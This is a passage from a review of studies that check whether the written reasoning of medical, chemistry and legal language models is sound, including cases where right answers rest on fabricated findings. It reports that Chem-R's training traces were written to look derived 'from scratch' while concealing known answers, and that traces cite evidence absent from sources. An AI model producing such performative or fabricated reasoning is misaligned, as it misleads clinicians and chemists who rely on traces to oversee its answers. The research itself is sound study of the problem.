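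The other three cases were more varied. In the case of a newborn vomiting bile, the model kept to a diagnosis of a typical blockage of the duodenum, even though the late onset and a normal prenatal scan suggested otherwise. Moëll and colleagues call this anchoring, which means holding on to an early diagnosis despite later evidence against it. In a case of respiratory failure, the model gave too much weight to the microscopic appearance of a blood vessel. In a biochemistry question, it correctly identified the enzyme hexokinase but described its maximum rate as high rather than low.

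Terms such as anchoring come from research on human error. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the study's preprint, describes applying them to a language model as speculative and based only on analysis of the text. Anchoring in a trace means only that the written argument never departs from the first diagnosis.

A larger study shows that some apparent model errors come from flawed questions. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, ran o1, a general model, on all 1,273 MedQA test questions. It missed 63. The researchers traced each of these questions to the examination bank it came from. Fourteen lacked a figure needed to answer them, and 12 contained ambiguities that the original publishers had since corrected. These 26 questions made up 41% of the apparent errors, leaving 37 confirmed errors.

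One of the faulty questions describes a three-month-old with a heart murmur and asks for the underlying abnormality. The publisher later added that the infant's muscles went into spasm when a nurse or doctor took the blood pressure, a sign that distinguishes a chromosome deletion from the effects of alcohol in pregnancy. Without that detail, a trace attributing the murmur to alcohol could be reasonable and still count as wrong. The same may apply to some of DeepSeek R1's seven errors, since those questions came from the same collection. Moëll and colleagues themselves describe hydroxychloroquine as an alternative first-line treatment for porphyria.

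Neither o1 nor o3-mini explicitly flagged any of the flawed questions. This is itself a reasoning failure, because a careful clinician who needed a missing scan would ask for it. Liu and colleagues looked for flaws only in questions that o1 answered incorrectly, so o1 may also have chosen the right letter on questions that lacked an essential figure. Its reasoning on those questions could not have rested on the evidence they were meant to test.

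Two authors, a physician and a biomedical informatics researcher, sorted the reasoning behind the 37 confirmed errors into four categories: information synthesis, therapeutic decisions, diagnostic reasoning and foundational principles. They read the traces independently in batches of five, comparing notes and revising the categories until they had covered every trace. They then applied the scheme to three more general models. Because o1 doesn't show users its own trace, they had prompted it to write out its reasoning, and that text may differ from what the model generated internally.

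#### Length as a warning sign

Moëll and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1's longer responses were more likely to be wrong, whereas those under about 5,000 characters were strongly associated with correct answers. They propose this threshold as a practical measure of confidence and suggest that a long trace may reflect uncertainty or an attempt to justify a wrong conclusion. A simpler explanation is that difficult questions lead to both longer traces and more errors. The sample included only seven wrong answers, so the threshold might be quite different in another sample.

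Liu and colleagues obtained a different result when they artificially lengthened traces. In a small model derived from DeepSeek R1, they amplified internal signals that are active around typical reasoning words. Traces became much longer and accuracy on MedQA rose slightly, from 56.8% to 59.7%, but the researchers found no significant correlation between length and accuracy. Length might still help a hospital decide which answers to check first. The two studies give no basis for using it to find unsound reasoning behind right answers, because neither compared the lengths of sound and unsound traces that led to right answers.

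#### Right answers that disregard the evidence

*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) tested language models, including the general model GPT-3.5-turbo, on radiology questions with and without a system that searches for relevant medical text in several steps. On average, the models got 14.3% of the questions wrong without the system but right with it.

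The researchers also examined representative cases and described three types of error. In reasoning shortcuts, the model relied on a familiar diagnostic pattern without checking it against the retrieved text. In context integration errors, it interpreted individual findings correctly but didn't combine them into a coherent diagnosis. In context independence errors, it disregarded the evidence but still gave the correct answer. These examples don't measure how often each type occurs. A hospital that adds a search system so that staff can check the basis of each answer would want to know how common context independence errors are.

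### A model trained to extract trial results

The clearest comparison between two training methods comes from *Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning* (Pronesti, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a model trained to find the numbers needed for systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials on the same question. The model receives the full text of a trial paper, a comparison (such as a drug against placebo) and an outcome. If the outcome is an event, such as death, the model must report the number of events and the total number of patients in each group. If the outcome is a measured quantity, it must report the mean, the standard deviation and the number of patients for each group.

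The researchers trained two versions of the same general model, Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned one on example traces that a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, had written with the correct numbers in front of it. They trained the other with GRPO, with this reward:

R = 0.8 × correctness + 0.1 × answer format + 0.1 × trace format

If the model identifies the type of outcome correctly, its correctness score is (1 + m) / (1 + n), where n is the number of values required and m is the number that match. Otherwise the score is 0. With three of four values right, correctness is 0.8, and a properly formatted response receives a reward of 0.84. The trace format score depends only on whether the response has a marked reasoning section. The reward therefore gives partial credit for the final answer but does not penalize false statements in the reasoning.

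Pronesti and colleagues then labelled the reasoning behind individual numbers in 30 studies, which gave 132 labels for each version.

| Label | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct number and reasoning, source traceable | 42 | 34 |
| Correct number and reasoning, source not traceable | 39 | 24 |
| Correct reasoning, incorrect number | 37 | 41 |
| Correct number, incorrect reasoning | 3 | 13 |
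| Numbers copied without reasoning | 6 | 0 |
| Reasoning refers to material not in the paper | 5 | 20 |

The researchers report correct reasoning in 61% of cases after reinforcement learning and 44% after fine-tuning. These percentages cover only the first two rows, where the number is also correct. Including the third row raises them to 89% and 75%. Fabricated reasoning was much rarer after reinforcement learning, at 3.8% compared with 15.2% after fine-tuning. A correct number with incorrect reasoning occurred in 2.3% of cases (three cases) after reinforcement learning and 9.8% after fine-tuning. The paper prints the first figure as 2.72%, apparently transposing two digits of 2.27%.

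The share of right answers with bad reasoning is more useful here, but it can only be given as a range because the labels for copied numbers and fabricated reasoning don't show whether the number was right. If none of the numbers with those labels were right, 3 of the reinforcement-learning version's 84 right numbers (4%) had unsound reasoning, compared with 13 of 71 (18%) for the fine-tuned version. If all of them were right, the figures are 14 of 95 (15%) and 33 of 91 (36%). The reinforcement-learning version, which was trained on final answers, did better under either assumption.

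This result is evidence against the view that rewarding final answers inevitably makes reasoning worse, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that no clinician appears to have been involved. Two co-authors studying for master's degrees in language processing had marked where the correct numbers appeared in the trials, and the paper does not identify who labelled the models' reasoning. The lack of a clinician matters less here than it would for a diagnosis, because the task consists largely of finding numbers in tables.

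The comparison is also a weakness because Pronesti and colleagues did not label the reasoning of the original Qwen model. Reinforcement learning may have improved the traces, or fine-tuning may have damaged them. The fine-tuned version had learned to imitate explanations whose writer already knew the answer, which may have taught it to produce a plausible source whether or not it had found one.

The researchers illustrate the difference with a trial of belimumab, a drug for lupus. The question was how many patients had at least one serious adverse event. In its trace, the fine-tuned version counted deaths, one in the drug group and none in the placebo group, but its answer was ten events in the drug group and five in the placebo group. Anyone comparing the trace with the answer would notice the mismatch.

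The other version found the right row of the table, where 16.2% of 111 patients on the drug and 19.5% of 113 on placebo had such an event. It answered 17 and 22 patients. Pronesti and colleagues chose this example to show good reasoning and present the inference as correct, but a reader has to redo the arithmetic to see that 16.2% of 111 is 18 to the nearest whole number. The trace contains no calculation that would lead to 17.

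### Physicians' ratings of TrustMed-RL

For a larger review of correct answers, Zhan and colleagues sampled 200 simulated consultations conducted by the medical model TrustMed-RL, all with diagnoses that an automated evaluator had judged correct or largely correct. Two senior physicians read the evidence the model had obtained, its reasoning at each turn, its final rationale and the reference diagnosis. The review used three ratings, each from 1 to 5.

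| Criterion | Mean | Scores of 4 or 5 | Scores of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings interpreted correctly | 4.33 | 79.0% | 4.0% |
| Evidence used to form and revise the diagnosis | 4.06 | 72.0% | 5.5% |
| Stated findings supported by information received | 4.39 | 83.0% | 6.0% |

In 134 consultations (67%) all three scores were at least 4, and in 18 (9%) at least one score was 1 or 2. In the other 48, the lowest score was 3. So 9% of the diagnostically accepted consultations had faulty reasoning, or 33% if a score of 3 counts as a fault. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the rationales were generally well grounded and coherent, which is fair for the average consultation. For a physician deciding whether to rely on a particular consultation, the 12 with low grounding scores are more worrying, because in those the model presented findings without adequate support.

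The physicians also knew the reference diagnosis, and the sample contained only accepted results. Both could have made them more lenient. The published results contain one score per criterion for each consultation and no measure of agreement between the two physicians, so readers can't tell how many of the high scores both physicians supported.

#### What counted as a correct diagnosis

TrustMed-RL's accuracy on 2,500 rare-disease cases was 37.1%, but only 15.3% under a stricter standard. Ordinary accuracy accepts either a "full" match, which names the same disease completely, or a "core" match, which names the right disease but omits or misstates a relevant detail, such as its subtype, cause, site or stage. Strict accuracy requires a full match for every condition in the reference diagnosis.

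About 59% of the accepted diagnoses (21.8 of the 37.1 percentage points) therefore had at least one detail missing or wrong. This complicates the physicians' review, because the sample included diagnoses that were only largely correct. A model that names the right cancer but the wrong subtype may have reasoned incorrectly about the detail that determines treatment, yet the consultation still counts as a success in the sample. Zhan and colleagues don't report the ratings separately for full and core matches.

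The evaluator can also mislabel the kind of match between two diagnoses. The researchers tested the two models they used as judges on 139 pairs of diagnoses on which automated judges had tended to disagree. The two models assigned the same label as a panel of physicians and other language models only 46% and 51% of the time. These pairs were chosen to be difficult, so agreement on ordinary ones should be higher.

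#### Evidence gathered and evidence used

Zhan and colleagues also measured how often models reached a correct diagnosis after obtaining at least half of the available test findings. When only these diagnoses counted, TrustMed-RL's accuracy fell from 37.1% to 32.5%. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a general model, fell from 37.9% to 25.7%, so it had obtained less than half of the findings in about a third of its correct diagnoses. The fine-tuned version of TrustMed-RL that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning lost about a quarter of its accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that training can make a medical model investigate more thoroughly, although TrustMed-RL's reward explicitly encouraged it to obtain specialists' reports on images.

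A model can receive a finding and still fail to use it. In a sample consultation in the paper, a 27-year-old man had a lump in his right testicle. The examination found a firm nodule there and multiple elastic, painless nodules in both groins. The next four times the model ranked the possible diagnoses, its reasoning left out the groin nodules, though swollen lymph nodes could help show whether the man had a lymphoma or a tumour that had spread. The reasoning did include a normal left testicle, but the written examination and the radiologist's report described only the right one, so the model either inferred this from the ultrasound image or made it up.

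Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at detecting faulty evidence. In some test cases, the researchers substituted an image of the wrong part of the body. The fine-tuned model detected 73.3% of these substitutions before reinforcement learning and 52.6% after it. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the training signal for such cases was too coarse. A physician who sees that the model ordered the right scan and obtained the specialist's report could easily assume that it had also checked the image.

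### The developers' account of Gazal-R1

The evidence on Gazal-R1, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, comes from its developers (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025, *Gazal-R1*). They first fine-tuned a general Qwen model on 107,033 synthetic examples of clinical reasoning and about 33,000 other medical questions with explanations. They then trained it with GRPO on multiple-choice questions, using a reward that covered accuracy, format and aspects of the reasoning. The model scored 87.1% on MedQA.

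Adly and colleagues warn that multiple-choice training can lead to what they call false positive verification, where the checker accepts a correct letter even if the model chose it through incorrect reasoning. A blind guess passes one time in four when there are four options, and much less often when the model has to write the name of a disease.

Their account is credible because it goes against their interest, and because one of the three, Fawzy, is a physician who checked the generated responses. However, it describes a risk they encountered in training and does not count how many correct letters had illogical reasons, so it is not comparable to the percentages from other reviews.

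How the developers shaped the traces also affects what a physician can learn from them. Each artificial example had to contain at least eight steps of no more than ten words each. Ten words may be too few for a clinically important qualification, and a simple case may not need eight steps. During reinforcement learning, a length penalty cut the average response from about 1,428 tokens to 245, before it rose again to 465. If a trace omits an alternative diagnosis, a physician can't tell whether the model failed to consider it or had learned to leave it out to avoid the penalty.

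### Errors that recur

Clinicians most consistently found that the models integrated evidence poorly. This problem is a separate category in both the work on o1 and the radiology study. DeepSeek R1 had difficulty with conflicting findings, and TrustMed-RL received its lowest ratings for using evidence to form and revise a diagnosis. In each case, the individual statements could be true while the conclusion failed to account for them together, so a reviewer has to list the important findings and check whether and how the trace used each one.

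Anchoring and omitted alternatives are closely related to this. Moëll and colleagues found both in the case of the vomiting newborn, and the reasoning shortcuts in radiology also involve settling on a familiar pattern too early. Models probably omit alternatives more often than the reviews suggest. When the first diagnosis happens to be right, an argument that never considered another one seems efficient, and only reviewers who rate the differential diagnosis separately are likely to object.

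Treatment errors can follow a correct diagnosis. DeepSeek R1 made four of its seven errors after recognising the condition, and Liu and colleagues needed a separate category for therapeutic decisions. Reviews that cover only diagnosis, such as those on rheumatoid arthritis, cannot detect this weakness. Clinicians may be most inclined to trust a treatment recommendation when the trace has identified the disease correctly.

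Both general and medical models cited evidence that was missing from their sources. Gemini cited an earlier diagnosis that was not in the patient's record, and the models trained on trial papers referred to data that the papers did not contain. These errors accounted for 4% of labels for the better of the two trial-extraction models and 15% for the other. TrustMed-RL's rate of low grounding scores was 6%. People without medical training could check for these errors, leaving physicians more time to look for evidence that a trace ignores.

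### Comparisons that the reviews do not allow

The 68% rate of flawed reasoning in general models and the 33% of consultations in which TrustMed-RL fell short of a good score come from different kinds of review, so the difference cannot be credited to medical training. The rheumatologists judged short explanations of a yes-or-no diagnosis, in which a minor flaw was enough to miss the top category. TrustMed-RL's physicians rated long consultations about rare diseases on five-point scales. No general model went through the same physician review, so how GPT-4o's consultations would have scored is unknown.

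These reviews also cannot show how much more often unsound reasoning accompanies wrong answers than right ones. Moëll and colleagues analysed only wrong answers, as did Liu and colleagues, while Zhan and colleagues had physicians read only accepted ones. Maharana and colleagues included both right and wrong answers but mostly report separate totals for diagnoses and explanations. The labels for trial extraction cover both right and wrong numbers, but annotators considered the reasoning correct for 41 of the fine-tuned version's wrong numbers. In that task, a reader who found the reasoning convincing would often have accepted a wrong number.

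The effect of the reward is even harder to isolate. In a direct test, physicians would read traces that one medical model wrote for the same cases before and after reinforcement learning on final answers, without knowing which version wrote each trace. The trial-extraction study comes closest, but it compares reinforcement learning with a different kind of training and has no physician review. In TrustMed-RL, physicians reviewed only the finished model, whose reward also depended on gathering evidence.

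## What chemists and structure checks found

Chemists rated Chem-R's reasoning an average of 4.75 out of 5 for chemical soundness. Researchers later used software to check the model's traces on one task and found that 35% named at least one functional group that appeared in neither the question nor any answer. Software can check many statements in a chemistry trace against the molecule's structure. A similar check would be hard to build for medicine, because no program can reliably decide whether a diagnosis gives a heart murmur the right weight.

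### The five reviewers of ether0

Narayanan and colleagues hired five evaluators to read ether0's traces. Three had doctorates in organic chemistry, one had a doctorate in chemical engineering, and one was a doctoral candidate in organic chemistry. Each received 15 traces and $10 per trace, and rated agreement with three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Genuineness: the trace contains no contrived or performative reasoning.
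- Faithful: the model arrived at its answer from the trace alone, without sudden leaps of judgement.
- Exploration: the trace shows non-linear reasoning, self-reflection or backtracking.

The researchers conclude that the reasoning is "generally coherent" and proceeds logically from question to answer. They show the ratings only in a chart, so readers have to rely mostly on this summary. They don't state whether the five evaluators read the same 15 traces or 75 different ones, or how many traces ended in a correct answer.

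The "faithful" rating measures whether the steps support the answer, which is one part of soundness. It does not measure faithfulness, because a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the model used those steps to reach its answer. An argument with no gaps would still deserve a 5 if the model had already chosen the molecule before writing it, and a model that did work from its trace would lose points for skipping an obvious step. The genuineness rating has a similar weakness, since a reader can only guess from the style whether the reasoning is a performance.

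None of the three statements covers whether the chemistry is correct, so a trace could misidentify a functional group and still score high on all three if it reasoned smoothly from the mistake and reconsidered once or twice.

The paper also includes an annotated trace from a question about the structure of a natural compound, which ether0 answered correctly and four general models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, failed. The compound was azaleatin, but ether0 apparently didn't know that name and called it "quercetin-C", meaning quercetin, a common plant pigment, with an extra methyl group. A chemist won't find "quercetin-C" in a reference work, but it would be harsh to count the label as a fabrication, because it stands for a real structure and the trace makes clear which one.

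Other invented words are harder to interpret. *ether0*, FutureHouse's announcement of the model (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025), mentions "reductamol", which appeared about 50 steps into a training run and recurred for the rest of it. The announcement also reports that the model sometimes omits parts of molecules or goes off on a tangent, and that its reasoning becomes stranger the longer it is trained. Some chemists found the reasoning helpful or interesting, and others found it "too alien to be useful". The announcement doesn't say how many chemists held each view, but its account is less favourable than the one-line summary in the same developers' paper.

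### The blind comparison with Chem-R

Wang and colleagues had chemists with doctorates compare Chem-R with ether0 and two general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The chemists rated 50 randomly sampled responses on six criteria. The paper doesn't give the number of chemists, and it is unclear whether the 50 responses are a total or a number per model. The main text describes a scale from 1 to 5 and the appendix one from 0 to 5. These are the average scores:

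| Model | Soundness | Coherence | Completeness | Justification | Clarity | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chem-R | 4.75 | 4.85 | 4.20 | 4.28 | 4.65 | 4.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.85 | 4.10 | 4.55 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 3.55 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| ether0 | 2.15 | 2.35 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 2.55 | 1.85 |

This rubric has a criterion for whether the chemistry is correct, which is one important advantage over ether0's. A 5 for soundness means flawless chemistry, a 4 means a minor inaccuracy of no consequence, and a 3 means noticeable errors. Chem-R averaged 4.75, so at least three-quarters of its ratings must have been 5.

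Wang and colleagues didn't tell the chemists which model had written which response, because Chem-R's traces have a distinctive style. For a reaction, Chem-R learned to analyse the reactants, identify their functional groups, decide on the reaction type and then predict the product. Hiding the model's name prevents bias towards the name, but a rater may still prefer the tidy format, and some of the criteria reward it directly.

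The raters also could not see how Chem-R learned this format. Another model wrote Chem-R's training examples from known answers, with instructions never to mention that it had been given the answers and to write "as if you are deducing the answer from scratch". Because Chem-R learned from text meant to look like a derivation, its traces would likely get high marks for coherence whether or not it derives its answers this way.

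Wang and colleagues describe "justification of the conclusion" as the faithfulness of the reasoning to the final answer. Like the "faithful" rating for ether0, it rates the written argument. It also depends on whether the answer is correct, since only a correct conclusion can earn a 4 or 5. Gemini averaged 4.10, so if wrong answers earn at most 3, at least 55% of its sampled answers must have been right. But the paper gives Gemini an accuracy or exact-match score on seven benchmark tasks, and Gemini reached 55% on only one of them (56% for molecular properties). Its next-best score was 35%. Either the sample contained unusually many questions that Gemini could answer, or the chemists gave high marks to convincing arguments for wrong answers. The paper doesn't report whether the chemists had the correct answers.

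ether0's scores are also hard to reconcile with the verdict of FutureHouse's own reviewers. On Wang and colleagues' scale, a 2 for logical coherence means that the reasoning is disjointed and hard to follow, and ether0 averaged 2.35. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. ether0 learned to answer with a molecule or a reaction, and the announcement reminds users to ask only questions that have a molecule as the answer. Chem-R's benchmark also includes yes-or-no questions about reaction yields, on which ether0 scored 3%, far below what guessing would achieve. If the sample included such questions, the chemists were partly rating ether0 on work it could not do. Each team also organised the review of its own model, and in both cases that model did well.

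### Checking a claim against a molecule

Li and colleagues used molecular graphs to check traces, rather than relying on anyone's impression of them. Software can store a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. A functional group is a small pattern in this graph. A carboxylic acid group, for example, is a carbon atom with a double bond to one oxygen atom and a single bond to another that carries a hydrogen.

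RDKit, an open-source chemistry program, can search a molecule for structural patterns written in a query language called SMARTS. For example, it finds the carboxylic acid pattern in acetic acid, CC(=O)O, but not in ethanol, CCO. Chemists therefore have no room to disagree about whether either molecule contains a carboxylic acid.

To check a trace, the researchers' program first separates it from the answer. It then searches the trace for the names of groups and ring systems listed in a hand-made library, which includes synonyms. On one task, it uses context to exclude groups that belong to a different molecule. For instance, a description may say that a compound derives from an alcohol, although the compound is no longer one. For each remaining claim, the program searches the relevant structures for the pattern of the named group or ring system.

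Where the program looks for a claimed group depends on the task. In caption-to-molecule generation, where the model turns a written description into a SMILES string, the program checks the description, the model's answer and the reference molecule. In retrosynthesis, where the model works backwards from a product to the starting materials, the program checks the product and the proposed starting materials. A claim counts as a fabrication only if the group is missing from everything checked for that task.

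In the nitrogen case, Chem-R's trace includes the claim that the molecule contains nitrogen. The description doesn't support this, and the predicted molecule, which is identical to the reference molecule, has no nitrogen atom. The program therefore records a fabrication, even though the answer is correct.

Suppose Chem-R had written the same sentence and then answered with a wrong molecule that did contain nitrogen. The program would record an error in the answer but not in the trace, because the claimed group appears in the model's own answer. This standard is lenient, and more so when the answer is wrong, because the program can then find a claimed group in either the model's answer or the correct molecule, instead of in just one molecule.

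Each trace receives a fabrication score:

score = κ × (unsupported claims / all claims found)

The constant κ is 75 for caption-to-molecule generation and 60 for the other tasks. If one of the five groups named in a caption-to-molecule trace is unsupported, the trace scores 75 × 0.2 = 15. A trace with a score of 0 counts as clean.

### Fabrications behind right answers

Li and colleagues ran this check on four released models. Chem-R, ether0 and ChemDFM-R (14 billion parameters) were trained for chemistry. The fourth was a small general model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Each model answered 16,107 questions across twelve tasks.

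Even the best of the four models fabricated about 14% of the groups it named, and Chem-R fabricated 22.6%. The chemistry models did better than the general one, so reviewers who had seen only a general model's traces would have expected worse from them.

The researchers give the most detail on Chem-R's 3,300 responses for caption-to-molecule generation. The first row of this table comes directly from their results, and the second follows from the 35% of all traces that contained a fabrication.

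| | No fabrication found | At least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right answer | 28% | 13% |
| Wrong answer | 37% | 22% |

Chem-R answered 41% of the questions exactly right. About 31% of those right answers came with at least one fabricated claim, slightly less than the share among wrong answers (about 37%). The correlation between the fabrication score and an exactly right answer was below 0.02 in absolute value. It was also close to zero for describing molecules (−0.04) and for retrosynthesis (−0.05).

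The lenient treatment of wrong answers may have hidden part of the relationship. If the program had compared every trace with the reference molecule alone, more of the claims in traces with wrong answers would probably have failed. The result for right answers doesn't have this problem, because the model's answer and the reference are the same molecule.

The 31% also doesn't represent Chem-R's rate on other tasks. Its mean fabrication scores were 6.7 on caption-to-molecule generation and 15.1 on retrosynthesis, or roughly 9% and 25% of the groups named in an average trace after allowing for the different constants. The retrosynthesis figure may be higher partly because of the program's rules. A retrosynthesis trace can legitimately mention a group in a catalyst or an intermediate, but the program accepts only groups in the product and the starting materials.

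Li and colleagues looked for simpler warning signs and found none that worked. When each model answered the same question ten times, its answers varied by a similar amount on average to those of the other models, even though the models' error rates differed several-fold. This comparison uses one average per model, so it can't rule out that variation is informative about individual responses. Length wasn't a reliable sign either. Models that wrote more tended to fabricate more, but after the researchers retrained a version of Chem-R against fabrication, its traces contained far fewer false claims and were about as long as before.

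Three of the researchers, Jiatong Li, Weida Wang and Xiao-yong Wei, had helped build the original Chem-R and had described it as chemically sound. Their findings are more credible because they reflect badly on this earlier work, though the researchers also had the retrained version to present as a remedy.

### Changing the trace to see whether the answer changes

A model that makes a false statement about nitrogen and then answers correctly may not have used the statement. Li and colleagues checked this with perturbation tests. They took responses with correct answers, changed something in the trace or the question, and let the model write the answer again. The table gives the results for Chem-R. Its rows use three different sets of responses, so only figures for the same set are directly comparable.

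| Change | Responses | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group names in the trace replaced by synonyms | about 4,950 | 2.3% |
| Group names in the trace replaced by wrong ones | 4,950 | 7% |
| Whole trace replaced by one about another molecule | 4,950 | about 30% |
| Wrong group names in the trace | 669 | 5.1% |
| Wrong group name in the question | the same 669 | 41.3% |
| Wrong group names in the trace | those with a drafted structure | 5.7% |
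| Drafted structure in the trace replaced by a wrong one | the same responses | 11.4% |

The synonyms serve as a control because they leave the meaning unchanged, so the 2.3% measures how often the answer changes just because the wording does. Wrong names in the trace caused Chem-R to lose slightly more correct answers than synonyms did. When the question contained the same kind of error, it lost about two-fifths of them. The researchers repeated the comparison with ChemDFM-R and the retrained Chem-R. Across models and tasks, wrong names in the trace made 1% to 11% of correct answers wrong, compared with 16% to 78% for wrong names in the question.

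A second test, which didn't require generating new answers, had a similar result. The researchers kept the correct answer fixed and measured the probability the model assigned to it before and after a change to the trace or the question. One wrong group name in Chem-R's trace lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.0007, and one in the question lowered it by 0.20. For a 40-token answer, the first change makes the correct answer about 3% less probable, and the second makes it about 3,000 times less probable (e^(40 × 0.20) ≈ 2,980).

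If the question in these tests already names the group, the model can ignore a corrupted copy in the trace and rely on the question. The same objection applied to the sprint example in Levy and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues therefore separated the claims that repeat the question from those the model had derived. Changing either kind had very little effect, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation.

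Another possibility is that the model detects the error, since the replacement names were random and a random group will often contradict the rest of the trace and the question. A chemist would also ignore such a slip in a colleague's notes, even if the notes were otherwise the basis of the answer. The tests show that a wrong name rarely misleads the model, but they are weaker evidence that the right name contributed nothing when it was there.

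Replacing the whole trace had a larger effect. When Chem-R had to continue from reasoning about another molecule, about 30% of its correct answers became wrong, so the trace has some influence. The other 70% stayed correct, apparently because the description alone was enough to answer those questions.

To find out which part of the trace matters, the researchers took the SMILES fragments that Chem-R often writes before its answer and replaced them with valid but wrong structures, leaving the prose unchanged. This made 11.4% of the correct answers wrong, twice as many as when they inserted wrong group names in the same responses. Removing the fragments did less harm than replacing them, so in some cases the model had evidently followed the wrong structure and not merely lacked the right one.

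Drafts seem to matter even when they don't contain a full answer for the model to copy. In 77% of the traces with a draft, the draft was only part of the structure. Replacing these partial drafts spoiled 11.5% of the answers, almost the same share.

ChemDFM-R included a drafted structure in only 8% of its correct traces. Its answers seemed to depend more on words for the molecular framework, the positions of groups and parts of chemical names. For ether0, the researchers estimated how sensitive the answer was to each token in the trace. SMILES fragments had 1.6 times the average influence per token, and functional group names had 0.6 times. This suggests that ether0 also uses drafts, but the researchers don't report testing what happens when the drafts are replaced, so the evidence is weaker than for Chem-R.

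Li and colleagues describe a chemical trace as a scratchpad on which hallucinations are common. They conclude that it is neither a faithful explanation nor wholly a post-hoc rationale. The evidence for Chem-R supports this description well. Its sentences about functional groups are often false and rarely affect the answer, while its draft fragments of notation sometimes do. This is a problem for human readers, because the sentences are the part that looks like an explanation. Even these drafts had only a modest effect, and nearly nine in ten correct answers stayed correct despite a wrong draft.

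### What the ratings and the software miss

The chemists' ratings of Chem-R are hard to reconcile with the software's results. At least 75% of the ratings for soundness were 5, the score for flawless chemistry, but only 65% of the caption-to-molecule traces were free of fabrications. The chemists probably read a different mix of tasks, so the figures don't prove that they missed anything. Still, a false mention of an amide is easy to overlook in a long, orderly trace, especially when the rater has six criteria to score. The doctors who overlooked invented symptoms in GPT-3.5's explanations made the same kind of mistake.

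An average rating also can't show how many traces contained a false statement. The same average could come from a few bad traces among many good ones or from a small flaw in most of them. The software directly counts the traces with false statements and can process thousands of traces, whereas Wang and colleagues' chemists rated only 50 responses.

The software, however, recognises only what is in its library. It misses false claims in unfamiliar wording, and it cannot assess a reaction mechanism or an argument about why one product forms rather than another. It mainly checks whether a group is present, so a trace that puts a real group in the wrong position could still pass. A trace is called clean if the software found no fabrication, but it may contain serious errors of other kinds.

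Li and colleagues had one author with expertise in chemistry check whether the traces actually made 257 of the claims the program extracted. The reviewer didn't know which model had written each claim or the program's decision about it. The trace did make the claim in 249 cases (96.9%). Li and colleagues don't know how many claims the program misses, because nobody listed every claim in the traces.

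The remaining 3% could inflate the fabrication rate. If the program misreads a sentence and attributes a group to the molecule that the trace never claimed, the group will often be missing from the structures, and the program will record a fabrication. Such mistakes could account for up to three of the best released model's 14 percentage points, which would still leave a rate of 11%. A second auditor and a larger sample would make the figure more reliable. The paper also doesn't explain how the program counts a group that a model suggests and later rejects. A chemist would treat this as ordinary exploration, and ether0's reviewers had a separate statement for it.

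*From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked intermediate steps that a search for functional groups can leave out. It tested eight general models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 5,620 chemical questions, so the results don't describe models trained for chemistry. Each model had to fill in a template with its intermediate steps, such as the number of rings, the molecule's scaffold (its core framework) or the type of reaction. Software then checked the entries by rule and, where a question had a fixed answer, compared them with a reference solution.

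When the task was to improve a molecule's properties, the models' statements about changed functional groups passed the check about 99% of the time, but their statements about preserving the scaffold failed 73% to 83% of the time. A review limited to functional groups would have found almost no errors in these responses and missed the frequent errors about the scaffold.

The templates also exposed poor reasoning behind right answers. One task was to decide whether two SMILES strings represent the same molecule, as CCO and OCC do. GPT-5.2 was right 90.7% of the time, but only 23% of its responses passed all the rule-based checks on the steps, so at least two-thirds had a right answer but failed at least one check. However, a single wrong ring count is enough to fail a response, and the reasoning a model writes in a template may differ from what it would write without one.

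Some failures still need a chemist's judgement. In one example, Qwen3.5 Plus predicted the correct product of a reaction but gave a reaction type that differed from the reference. Chemists can sometimes classify the same reaction in more than one way, and the software can detect only that the two labels differ. Two other language models had written the candidate references after being given the correct answers, and experts audited a sample of 300. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a valid rationale can differ from the reference.

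## What lawyers found

Reviews of legal reasoning have mostly dealt with general models. Experts from a law faculty marked examination essays, and students labelled errors in step-by-step answers. None of the five studies in this section includes a lawyer's review of traces from a model trained by reinforcement learning on legal tasks.

### What a sound legal argument requires

A legal argument applies a general rule to particular facts. *LEGO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into provision, fact and conclusion, following the legal syllogism. Another common scheme, IRAC, divides it into issue, rule, application and conclusion.

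Under either scheme, the writer first has to choose the provision that governs the dispute, which may mean preferring a special rule to a general one. The writer must then state the provision's conditions and exceptions and show that the facts meet each condition and that no exception applies. The conclusion must be limited to the consequence that the provision allows. For example, someone entitled by law to compensation for a loss can't claim an agreed fee on that basis.

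A constructed example shows how a correct verdict can rest on the wrong provision. Suppose a statute lets a buyer cancel a purchase within one year of discovering that the seller deceived her. A separate provision gives her 90 days if she made a mistake that the seller did not cause. A dealer winds back a car's odometer, and the buyer cancels 60 days after finding out. The trace applies the 90-day provision and concludes that the cancellation is valid. A checker that looks only at the answer would give this full marks. But if she had cancelled six months after finding out, the same argument would have wrongly denied her the right to cancel.

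With a database of current law, a program could check whether a cited article exists and whether a quotation matches it. These checks would miss the error in the odometer case, because the cited provision exists and could be quoted perfectly. Finding that error requires someone who knows that the provision does not cover deception.

### Essays for the Japanese bar examination

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had legal experts mark essays by three general models: o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The questions came from the written test that future judges, prosecutors and attorneys in Japan must pass. Each question describes a long set of facts and asks for a reasoned legal analysis.

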